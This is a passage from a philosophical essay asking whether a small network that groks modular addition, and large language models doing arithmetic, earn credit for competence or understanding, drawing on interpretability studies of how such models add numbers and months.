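Beckmann and Queloz make the more ambitious claim that the modular addition circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding" in contemporary epistemology. Under these conditions, understanding involves explanatory connections, rests on truths, unifies and compresses many facts, includes grasping, and has some form of justification. If they are right, the network has achieved something that many philosophers consider greater than knowing separate facts.

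The network does best on the conditions of unification and compression, although a calculator does well on both too. The network uses one procedure for all 12,769 sums, which replaces a large collection of stored answers. Beckmann and Queloz cite DeMoss and others, who found that networks typically become simpler inside when they grok.

The conditions about explanation and truth are harder to assess. Beckmann and Queloz say that the circuit embodies explanatory connections and relies on true trigonometric identities. Adding angles helps explain why 55 + 71 is 13 modulo 113, since numbers on a clock behave like rotations. But something can rely on a truth without understanding it, as a bridge relies on the laws of mechanics. The circuit is more closely connected to its principle than the bridge is, because it represents each number by a position and uses those positions to work out the answer.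 But the weights represent only the numbers. The angle-addition rule describes how the weights combine those positions, and the network has no separate representation of the rule.

This makes grasping the most doubtful condition. Beckmann and Queloz count the network as grasping the principle because it answers all inputs correctly, not only those in its training data. They also say understanding helps an agent handle new circumstances and predict what would happen if things were different. The network can handle new cases within its table, but it does badly at predicting what would happen if things were different. A person who grasped why 55 + 71 is 13 modulo 113 could work out the answer for another modulus and use the same clock to subtract. The network can do neither without further training.

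Searle's Chinese room, which Ólafsson uses to introduce the difference between narrow and general AI, shows why right answers alone don't establish understanding. An English speaker in a room follows written instructions for matching Chinese symbols, and he answers questions in Chinese correctly without understanding a word. Beckmann and Queloz can partly answer this objection, because they base their claim on the network's internal organization as well as its answers. Ned Block imagined a machine that seems intelligent but only looks up replies in an enormous table, and it would not meet their conditions. But if the man in the room followed instructions for adding angles, the room would contain the right kind of procedure, and it would still be unclear whether he, or anything else in the room, grasped the principle.

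The calculator presents the same problem without a person inside. It applies one valid procedure to every sum, with no stored list of answers. If implementing such a procedure amounts to grasping its principle, then calculators grasp addition. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its procedure, whereas engineers supplied the calculator's. That might support saying that training resembled learning, but it is a weaker reason to say that the finished network grasps anything, because a copy of its weights would have the same abilities without having discovered anything.

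The case for justification is that the circuit has a wide scope, is used consistently and reflects a pursuit of simplicity through weight decay. Its scope is wide within a single table, and a trained network does treat its inputs consistently. But researchers imposed the weight decay, and the network can't weigh simplicity against anything else or give it as a reason, so the pursuit of simplicity belongs to the training procedure.

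Beckmann and Queloz qualify their claim by calling this form of understanding static, since the circuit stops changing when training ends and doesn't adapt to new challenges. Their word "functionally" can also be read modestly, to mean that the circuit serves some of the functions that understanding serves in people. The evidence supports that reading. It doesn't show that the network grasps the principle it implements, but step 4 doesn't require the network to grasp it.

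### Attributable to a competence or to an agent

Besides belief and understanding, agency might also separate the network from a human performer. Riggs requires a success to be attributable to someone "as an agent", and Brogaard relates this to an older debate about responsibility. Susan Wolf described a superficial sense in which a thing is responsible for an event if it plays an especially important causal role. A faulty valve can be responsible for a flood in this sense. Gary Watson objected that a purely causal notion obscures the difference "between persons and automata".

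Watson's own notion of attributability is more demanding. Conduct is attributable to an agent if it expresses her commitments to values and ends she has adopted as her own. She is then answerable for it, so others can properly question her about it. Brogaard argues that Riggs's idea of credit is closer to Watson's notion than to Wolf's superficial one. Greco also adds a responsibility condition to his account of knowledge, which requires the believer's dispositions to be the ones she shows when motivated to believe the truth.

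The network doesn't meet these standards. Its function gives its answers an aim, but the network hasn't adopted that aim as its own. If it gives a wrong answer, we can ask why the error occurred, but only the researchers, not the network, can answer for it.

The credit the network does earn is still more than superficial responsibility. The weights cause an early lucky answer just as surely as a late one, so causal importance alone can't distinguish the two. The late answer differs in that it achieves an aim through the exercise of a stable ability to achieve it, which is enough for Sosa's basic notion of an apt performance. In a note, Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio report J. Adam Carter's observation that such assessments apply even to lower animals that we wouldn't normally hold responsible for anything. They don't rule out that these animals could be responsible in the sense of attributability,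 but that would require a weaker notion than Watson's.

Step 4 is therefore true if "creditable" means attributable to a competence located in the network, but false if the success must also be attributable to the network as an agent. Step 4 gives no grounds for praise. The competence belongs to the network in the way that the ability to pump blood belongs to a heart, even though other things produced that ability and the heart has no view about what it is doing.

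## What the small network does not show about large language models

The addition network gets modest credit for competence because researchers looked inside it and found a method of adding. Large language models share its basic design and also answer sums correctly, along with many other questions. The addition network supports only one of the two conclusions that people might draw from it about whether these models deserve the same credit.

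### A conclusion about training and a conclusion about answers

The small network supports the conclusion that a network that learns only from examples, through small changes to its weights, can replace stored answers with a general method. It gives less support to the more ambitious conclusion that when a language model gets something right, its answer also came from a general method.

Beckmann and Queloz use the addition network to argue against the view that language models only match statistical patterns in their training text. That view gains some support from the simplicity of the models' training task, which is to predict the next word or part of a word. The addition network's training task was just as simple, and the network still developed a way of adding. This one case is enough to show that training on a simple task can have such a result.

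The addition network's success through competence doesn't tell us whether a particular correct answer from a language model also came from competence. Some small transformers fitted their training pairs and learned nothing more, as Power and colleagues found with x³ + xy² + y. Language models also differ from the addition network in ways that make their answers harder to trace.

| | Addition network | Large language model |
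|---|---|---|
| Tasks | One operation with one modulus | Very many, using the same weights |
| Possible inputs | 12,769 pairs | No fixed list |
| Passes over the training data | About 10,000 before it generalized | Usually few |
| Weight decay | Strong enough to clear out stored answers | Usually weaker |
| Test questions | Every pair left out of training | A sample, which may overlap with the training text |
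| Analysis | Researchers worked through the network by hand | Researchers study selected parts, often with automatic tools |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. Weaker weight decay makes stored answers more likely to survive, but some of Doshi and colleagues' networks kept their stored answers and could still add. A language model makes few passes over its data, so it gets little of the long training after memorization during which the addition network changed its method. But fresh examples also leave less to memorize, and Nanda and colleagues found no delay in generalization when they drew new sums at every step.

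The lack of a clean test set for large language models is a more serious problem. The argument that the small network had not memorized its answers relied on knowing exactly which pairs it had never seen. A sum such as 36 + 59 may well occur in a language model's training text, perhaps many times, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model calculated it rather than recalled it.

Ablation results are harder to interpret when the same weights handle many tasks. If a language model gets a sum wrong after part of it is removed, it may have lost the ability to add or the ability to read the question. *Assign and Add* (2026) gives a small-scale example, a model trained on modular sums with and without variables. In both cases, attention in the second layer finds the relevant information and a downstream circuit does the addition. Damage to the attention step could therefore ruin the answers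 while leaving the ability to add intact.

### Rough size and exact remainder

Researchers have studied how language models do ordinary addition, the obvious place to look for something like the Clock algorithm. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260, phrased in five ways, such as "Put together 15 and 93." It then answered 99.74% of the test sums correctly.

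They first read off the model's provisional answer at each layer by treating the internal state at that layer as the final one. Between layers 20 and 30, the provisional answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the right one. A model that looked up the whole sum in memory would more likely have gone straight to the right answer.

The scores for possible answers consisted largely of a few waves. For 15 + 93, slow waves raised the scores of all numbers near 108. Fast waves favoured numbers with the right remainder. One with a period of 2 favoured even numbers, and one with a period of 10 favoured numbers ending in 8. The five strongest waves together were enough to single out 108. The fast waves do modular addition with a very small modulus, so ordinary addition here includes a form of the addition network's task.

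Zhou and colleagues then filtered the slow or the fast waves out of different parts of the model. The table shows the model's accuracy after each change.

| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLP layers only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers mainly supplied the rough size of the answer, and attention mainly supplied the exact remainder. The errors fitted this split. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 and still get the last digit right. Without fast waves in attention, it missed by less than 6. These errors are better evidence for the split than the drop in accuracy alone, because many kinds of damage would lower accuracy but few would produce these particular mistakes.

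Accuracy on the test sums is weaker evidence than it looks. The training set contained 80% of the pairs, so if the split was random, about 80% of the test sums had appeared in training with the two numbers in the opposite order. The original training text may have contained some of the others.

The same study also shows that a high score reveals little about method. GPT-2-XL, trained on the sums from random starting weights, reached 94.44% accuracy but never developed the distinctive fast waves. It only approximated the answers and was often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 53.95%, but it reached 100% in all five runs when the researchers gave it fixed number embeddings from a model already trained on ordinary text.

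*Convergent Evolution* (2026) traces part of this variation to the way a model divides numbers into tokens. If every number up to the largest answer is a single token, several methods work, and the representation a network learns depends on the optimizer. If longer numbers span several tokens, the network has to add modulo 1,000 to get each piece of the answer, and circles appear. For example, the last three digits of 2,700 + 1,600 are 300 because 700 + 600 is 1,300, and the extra thousand carries over.

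Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models use the same waves without extra training on addition. They gave two other models, GPT-J and Phi-2, four worked examples followed by a sum, and both again relied on waves with periods of around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. GPT-J's wrong answers were off by a multiple of ten 93% of the time, and Phi-2's 73% of the time. The researchers could not inspect the internal workings of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or PaLM-2, but the same figure was 100% for both GPT models and 87% for PaLM-2. These errors fit a mechanism that gets the last digit right but misjudges the size of the answer. However, forgetting to carry also produces answers that are off by ten, so the errors alone don't identify the mechanism.

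### Numbers on a helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) made the stronger claim that language models use the Clock algorithm itself. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right, respectively.

In all three models, the internal state for a number resembled a helix, or coil. The pattern combines a straight line with four circles, on which the numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's position along the line gives its size, and its position on each circle gives its remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10 or 100. On the circle that repeats every 10, 36 lies at six tenths of a turn and 59 at nine tenths. Adding these angles gives one and a half turns, which ends at five tenths, the position of 95 and every other number ending in 5.

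To check that the models used this helical pattern, the researchers ran a model on one sum and saved its internal state for the first number. They then inserted that state while the model ran on a sum with a different first number, and measured how much the logit for the original answer rose. In GPT-J, inserting the whole state raised it by 8.34. Inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for a general statistical summary of the state and 3.09 for a polynomial curve.

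In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, carry the two helices to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into an answer. When the researchers kept about 1% of the neurons active and held the others at their average values, the model still completed 80% of the sums. Replacing those active neurons with fitted formulas preserved roughly three quarters of that performance. But in the main addition network, replacing most of the neurons with formulas left the loss almost unchanged.

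Kantamneni and Tegmark say they could not isolate the multiplication step, which turns the helices for the two numbers into a helix for the sum. The first account of the addition network also left this step unexplained. The evidence for a representation in which adding angles would work, and for a stage at which the sum appears, is therefore stronger than the evidence for the Clock algorithm itself. They add that the models might combine this algorithm with other methods, and that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models. Models that split numbers into single digits, such as Gemma-2-9B, need further steps to combine the digits.

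### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of narrow rules that each favour some answers over others, rather than with a robust algorithm or memorized answers. When Llama3-8B computes 226 − 68 = 158, one neuron, which responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Each raises the right answer's score slightly, and together they usually give it the highest score.

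A study of Llama3-8B found that about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. The researchers could classify 91% of these neurons under types of rule they had defined in advance. Removing all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the sums to which the rule applied by an average of 29%, from an initial 95%, and reduced accuracy on other sums by less. In a further test, the researchers chose neurons for each sum according to which rules should apply to it. Removing those neurons reduced accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for rules that did not apply.

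They also asked why the model makes mistakes. On the sums it got wrong, the relevant neurons gave less total support to the right answer. There was no shortage of rules for these sums, which had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones it got right. A general method like the Clock can also fail through small errors, but the addition network gives the right answer the highest score for every sum in the table.

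The bag of heuristics and the helix are overlapping explanations. A neuron that responds whenever the sum ends in 5 follows a narrow rule, but its response is also part of a wave that repeats every ten. In the addition network, too, each neuron only favours certain answers for certain inputs, and someone who looked at the neurons one by one might describe them as a bag of heuristics. We call the network's method an algorithm because a theory explains why these contributions lead to the right answer for every pair. Nikankin and colleagues do not deny that waves play a part, but they think many of the rules fall outside any such theory.

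Researchers at Anthropic found a similar mixture in 2025 when they traced 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one path placed the total at about 92, another gave its last two digits as 95, and a third gave its last digit as 5. The number nearest 92 that ends in 5 is 95. *Circuit Tracing* explains that such traces come from a "replacement model", in which more interpretable parts imitate and replace the MLP layers. A trace is therefore direct evidence about the replacement, and applies to the original model only to the extent that the two work alike.

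If much of a language model's arithmetic does come from narrow rules, its correct answers may still be creditable, because Sosa's definition of competence doesn't require an elegant basis in the performer. Llama3.1-8B gets 98% of sums below 100 right, which is hard to attribute to luck. But it is less clear which competence the model has. If different rules support different sums, then success on one range of numbers is weak evidence of success on another, and no single basis determines the competence's limits.

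### Adding months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, May 2026) tested the inference from small networks to large ones almost directly. The study found that Llama-3.1-8B works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would in an ordinary sum, and then converting 14 to February. Anyone familiar with the addition network would expect the model to turn halfway round a circle of twelve instead, because earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months and the days of the week in circles.

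For offsets no longer than one full cycle, the model was right 82% of the time for months, 92% for weekdays and 97% for hours. Feucht and colleagues searched its internal state for small sets of directions that encoded the starting month, the offset or the answer. When they transferred the starting month from a question about October into the question "two months after April", the model answered December. Such transfers worked more than 95% of the time just before the MLP in layer 18. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the MLP had combined the starting month and the offset.

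The researchers found the circle of months at the position of the starting month. At the last position, where the model combines its inputs, the answer had begun to emerge by layer 18, but they could not reliably find a circle for it until layers 22 to 25. So the model does not appear to do the addition on the circle.

The researchers then transferred states between ordinary sums and questions about months. Inserting the state for 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February. Transfers of this kind gave the predicted answer at least 40% of the time across months, weekdays and hours. In the opposite direction, inserting the state for "six months after August" into an ordinary sum made the model answer 14, or sometimes 114. These transfers worked in over 60% of cases and never produced the name of a month. Totals of 9 and 21 both correspond to September, but they produced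 different numbers when transferred into sums, so the model had not reduced the total modulo 12 at that stage.

Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's total, did the adding for all four tasks. They fell into separate groups for waves with different periods. The periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suited base ten rather than the twelve months or seven days. This is more orderly than a set of unrelated rules, at least for the small sums involved. But the researchers had to make the waves ten times their normal size to steer the model's answers, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the result.

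The model's correct answers about months draw on ordinary addition and on a separate ability to turn totals into months. They do not manifest a competence in modular addition, because the same model could not reliably do explicit addition modulo 7, 12 or 24. The second ability is weaker than the first. Most of the model's errors within one cycle came when the answer had to pass the end of the year. Even on questions the model got wrong, transferring its state into an ordinary sum revealed the right total 63% of the time. For the month twenty months after October, for example, the right total is 30 and the answer is June. In those cases, the model had apparently added correctly but failed to turn the total into the right month.

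### Late generalization in other networks

If a language model improved on unseen questions long after fitting its training data, as in grokking, that might be a sign that it had replaced memory with a general method, but it would not by itself show that the method covered the whole task. Wang and others (2024) found this kind of delay when they trained transformers to reason over stored facts. The networks' ability to make comparisons, such as which of two people is older, carried over to facts they had learned but never used in reasoning, but their ability at composition, which chains one fact to another, did not.

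*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* found grokking in networks that produce pictures. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the network had to draw the letter for the sum. The researchers trained on 90% of the pairs and held out both orders of a pair together, so the network could not answer a test question by reversing a training pair. When each letter had one fixed picture, accuracy on held-out pairs stayed near chance long after the network had fitted its training pairs, then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

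With 256 pictures per letter, the network settled which letter to draw in the early steps of removing noise and mostly refined the image in the later ones. When the researchers inserted a partly noisy picture of a wrong letter, the network could correct it only if enough steps remained. A measure of how strongly the network's internal activity concentrated in a few waves accounted for 84% of the variation across experiments in when correction stopped being possible. A correct letter would therefore be due mainly to the early steps, however well the later ones drew it. The researchers leave open how far these mechanisms extend beyond modular addition.

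The available evidence from a language model's training looks different. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of its original training. The narrow rules in the finished model appeared gradually. At each earlier stage, those rules accounted for an average of 79% of what all the rules then present contributed to accuracy. Removing 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage. The researchers concluded that the rules had not replaced some other mechanism.

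The earliest copy of the model they studied came from training step 23,000 of 143,000, because before that the model did arithmetic poorly. If the rules had replaced an earlier mechanism before then, they would have missed it. A language model also learns many tasks at different times, so sudden changes in particular abilities might be hard to see in its overall performance. But the change in the addition network isn't enough reason to assume that a similar one took place in a language model.

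### When a good circuit loses

A language model may contain a sound general method and still not use it for a given answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel, with little central control. Some retrieve memorized text, some exploit shallow correlations, and some apply general principles. These mechanisms may reinforce one another, or the shallow ones may outweigh the rest.

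Their clearest example is a study of syllogisms by Kim and others. A language model contained a circuit that handled the logical form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms responded to whether the statements were plausible. If all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, then some apples are institutions, but the model was less likely to accept this argument than an equally valid one concluding that apples are fruits. When the model accepts the argument about fruits, we can't tell from its answer whether logic or plausibility was responsible. Testing it on arguments where the two conflict separates sources that usually agree, just as training the addition networks on false answers does.

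Beckmann and Queloz find broader support in work by Merullo and others (2025) on loss curvature, which measures how sharply a model's average loss rises when its weights change slightly. Curvature is high for weights that matter for many kinds of input and low for weights that matter for only a few, because their effect almost disappears in the average. Removing the low-curvature components largely stopped a model from reciting memorized text and answering factual questions without a source. It did much less harm to logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text.

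Comparing kinds of task shows that different kinds of mechanism coexist in the same model and that researchers can partly separate them. But the comparison cannot establish whether a particular correct answer came from memory. A rarely used weight may be part of a sound method for an unusual problem rather than a stored answer.

Beckmann and Queloz see an early hint of such a mixture of mechanisms in the addition network, whose answers combine calculations at five frequencies. The comparison only partly fits, because the five calculations apply the same method on different circles, and each gives the right answer its highest score. In the syllogism case, one mechanism supports the right answer while another opposes it for a bad reason.

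They conclude that whatever understanding a language model has cannot support the trust we give to people who strive for a few unifying principles. A single correct answer can still manifest a competence if a sound circuit outweighs its shallow rivals and produces that answer, just as a person can reason well despite a strong prejudice. But the mix of sound and shallow circuits makes it harder to establish that the model deserves credit for an answer, and the model may not deserve credit for the next one.

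### Scores on new puzzles

Beckmann and Queloz also distinguish between principles a model learned in training and principles it works out on the spot. They cite the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case, as evidence that language models are weak at working out principles on the spot. That evidence is out of date, because scores on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, have risen steeply since its release in 2025.

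The higher scores are hard to explain if such models can only repeat what they memorized, because the puzzles are designed to be new to them. But the scores don't show how the models find the rules.

### Evidence that would justify credit

We can credit a language model's answer as we credit the addition network's only if we identify a mechanism and show that it produced the answer. The study of months comes closest among the cases described here. Feucht and colleagues located the step at which the model adds, and they predicted the effect of moving its result elsewhere. The transfers from ordinary sums also help rule out memory. If the model had recalled the answer to "two months after April", inserting a total of 14 should have left it saying June, not February.

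Those transfers show that the later layers can convert a total into a month. The transfers in the opposite direction show that the model forms such totals when it handles ordinary questions about months. Together, they are evidence that the model reaches many of its answers by adding and then converting the total into a month. But the transfers often failed, so they don't show that it reaches every correct answer this way.

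A researcher could remove the 28 neurons and see whether February remains the top answer, then do the same with 28 other neurons. If February remains the top answer without the original 28, something else was enough to produce it, and the answer may have been overdetermined. The researcher would also need to check that the model could still read the question. Such tests are practical for selected answers, but not for everything a language model might be asked. They also require access to the model's internal workings, which researchers outside the companies that make the most capable models generally lack. Even the 2026 study used a model from 2024.

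Most correct answers from language models haven't been examined in this way, but that doesn't mean they are lucky. If a model reliably answers questions correctly when they were written after its training, and when they are reworded in ways that shouldn't matter, that is evidence that it has some competence. If its mistakes also follow the pattern that a proposed method would produce, that is some evidence about which competence it has.

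A record of correct sums would be stronger evidence of calculation in a person than in a language model. We know roughly how much a person can memorize, so a student who gets a thousand unfamiliar sums right has almost certainly calculated them. A language model can store far more, so, as Beckmann and Queloz point out, behaviour that justifies attributing understanding to people may not justify attributing it to a model. A run of right answers may support crediting the model with some competence, but it does not show whether the model is adding, recalling sums or doing some of each.
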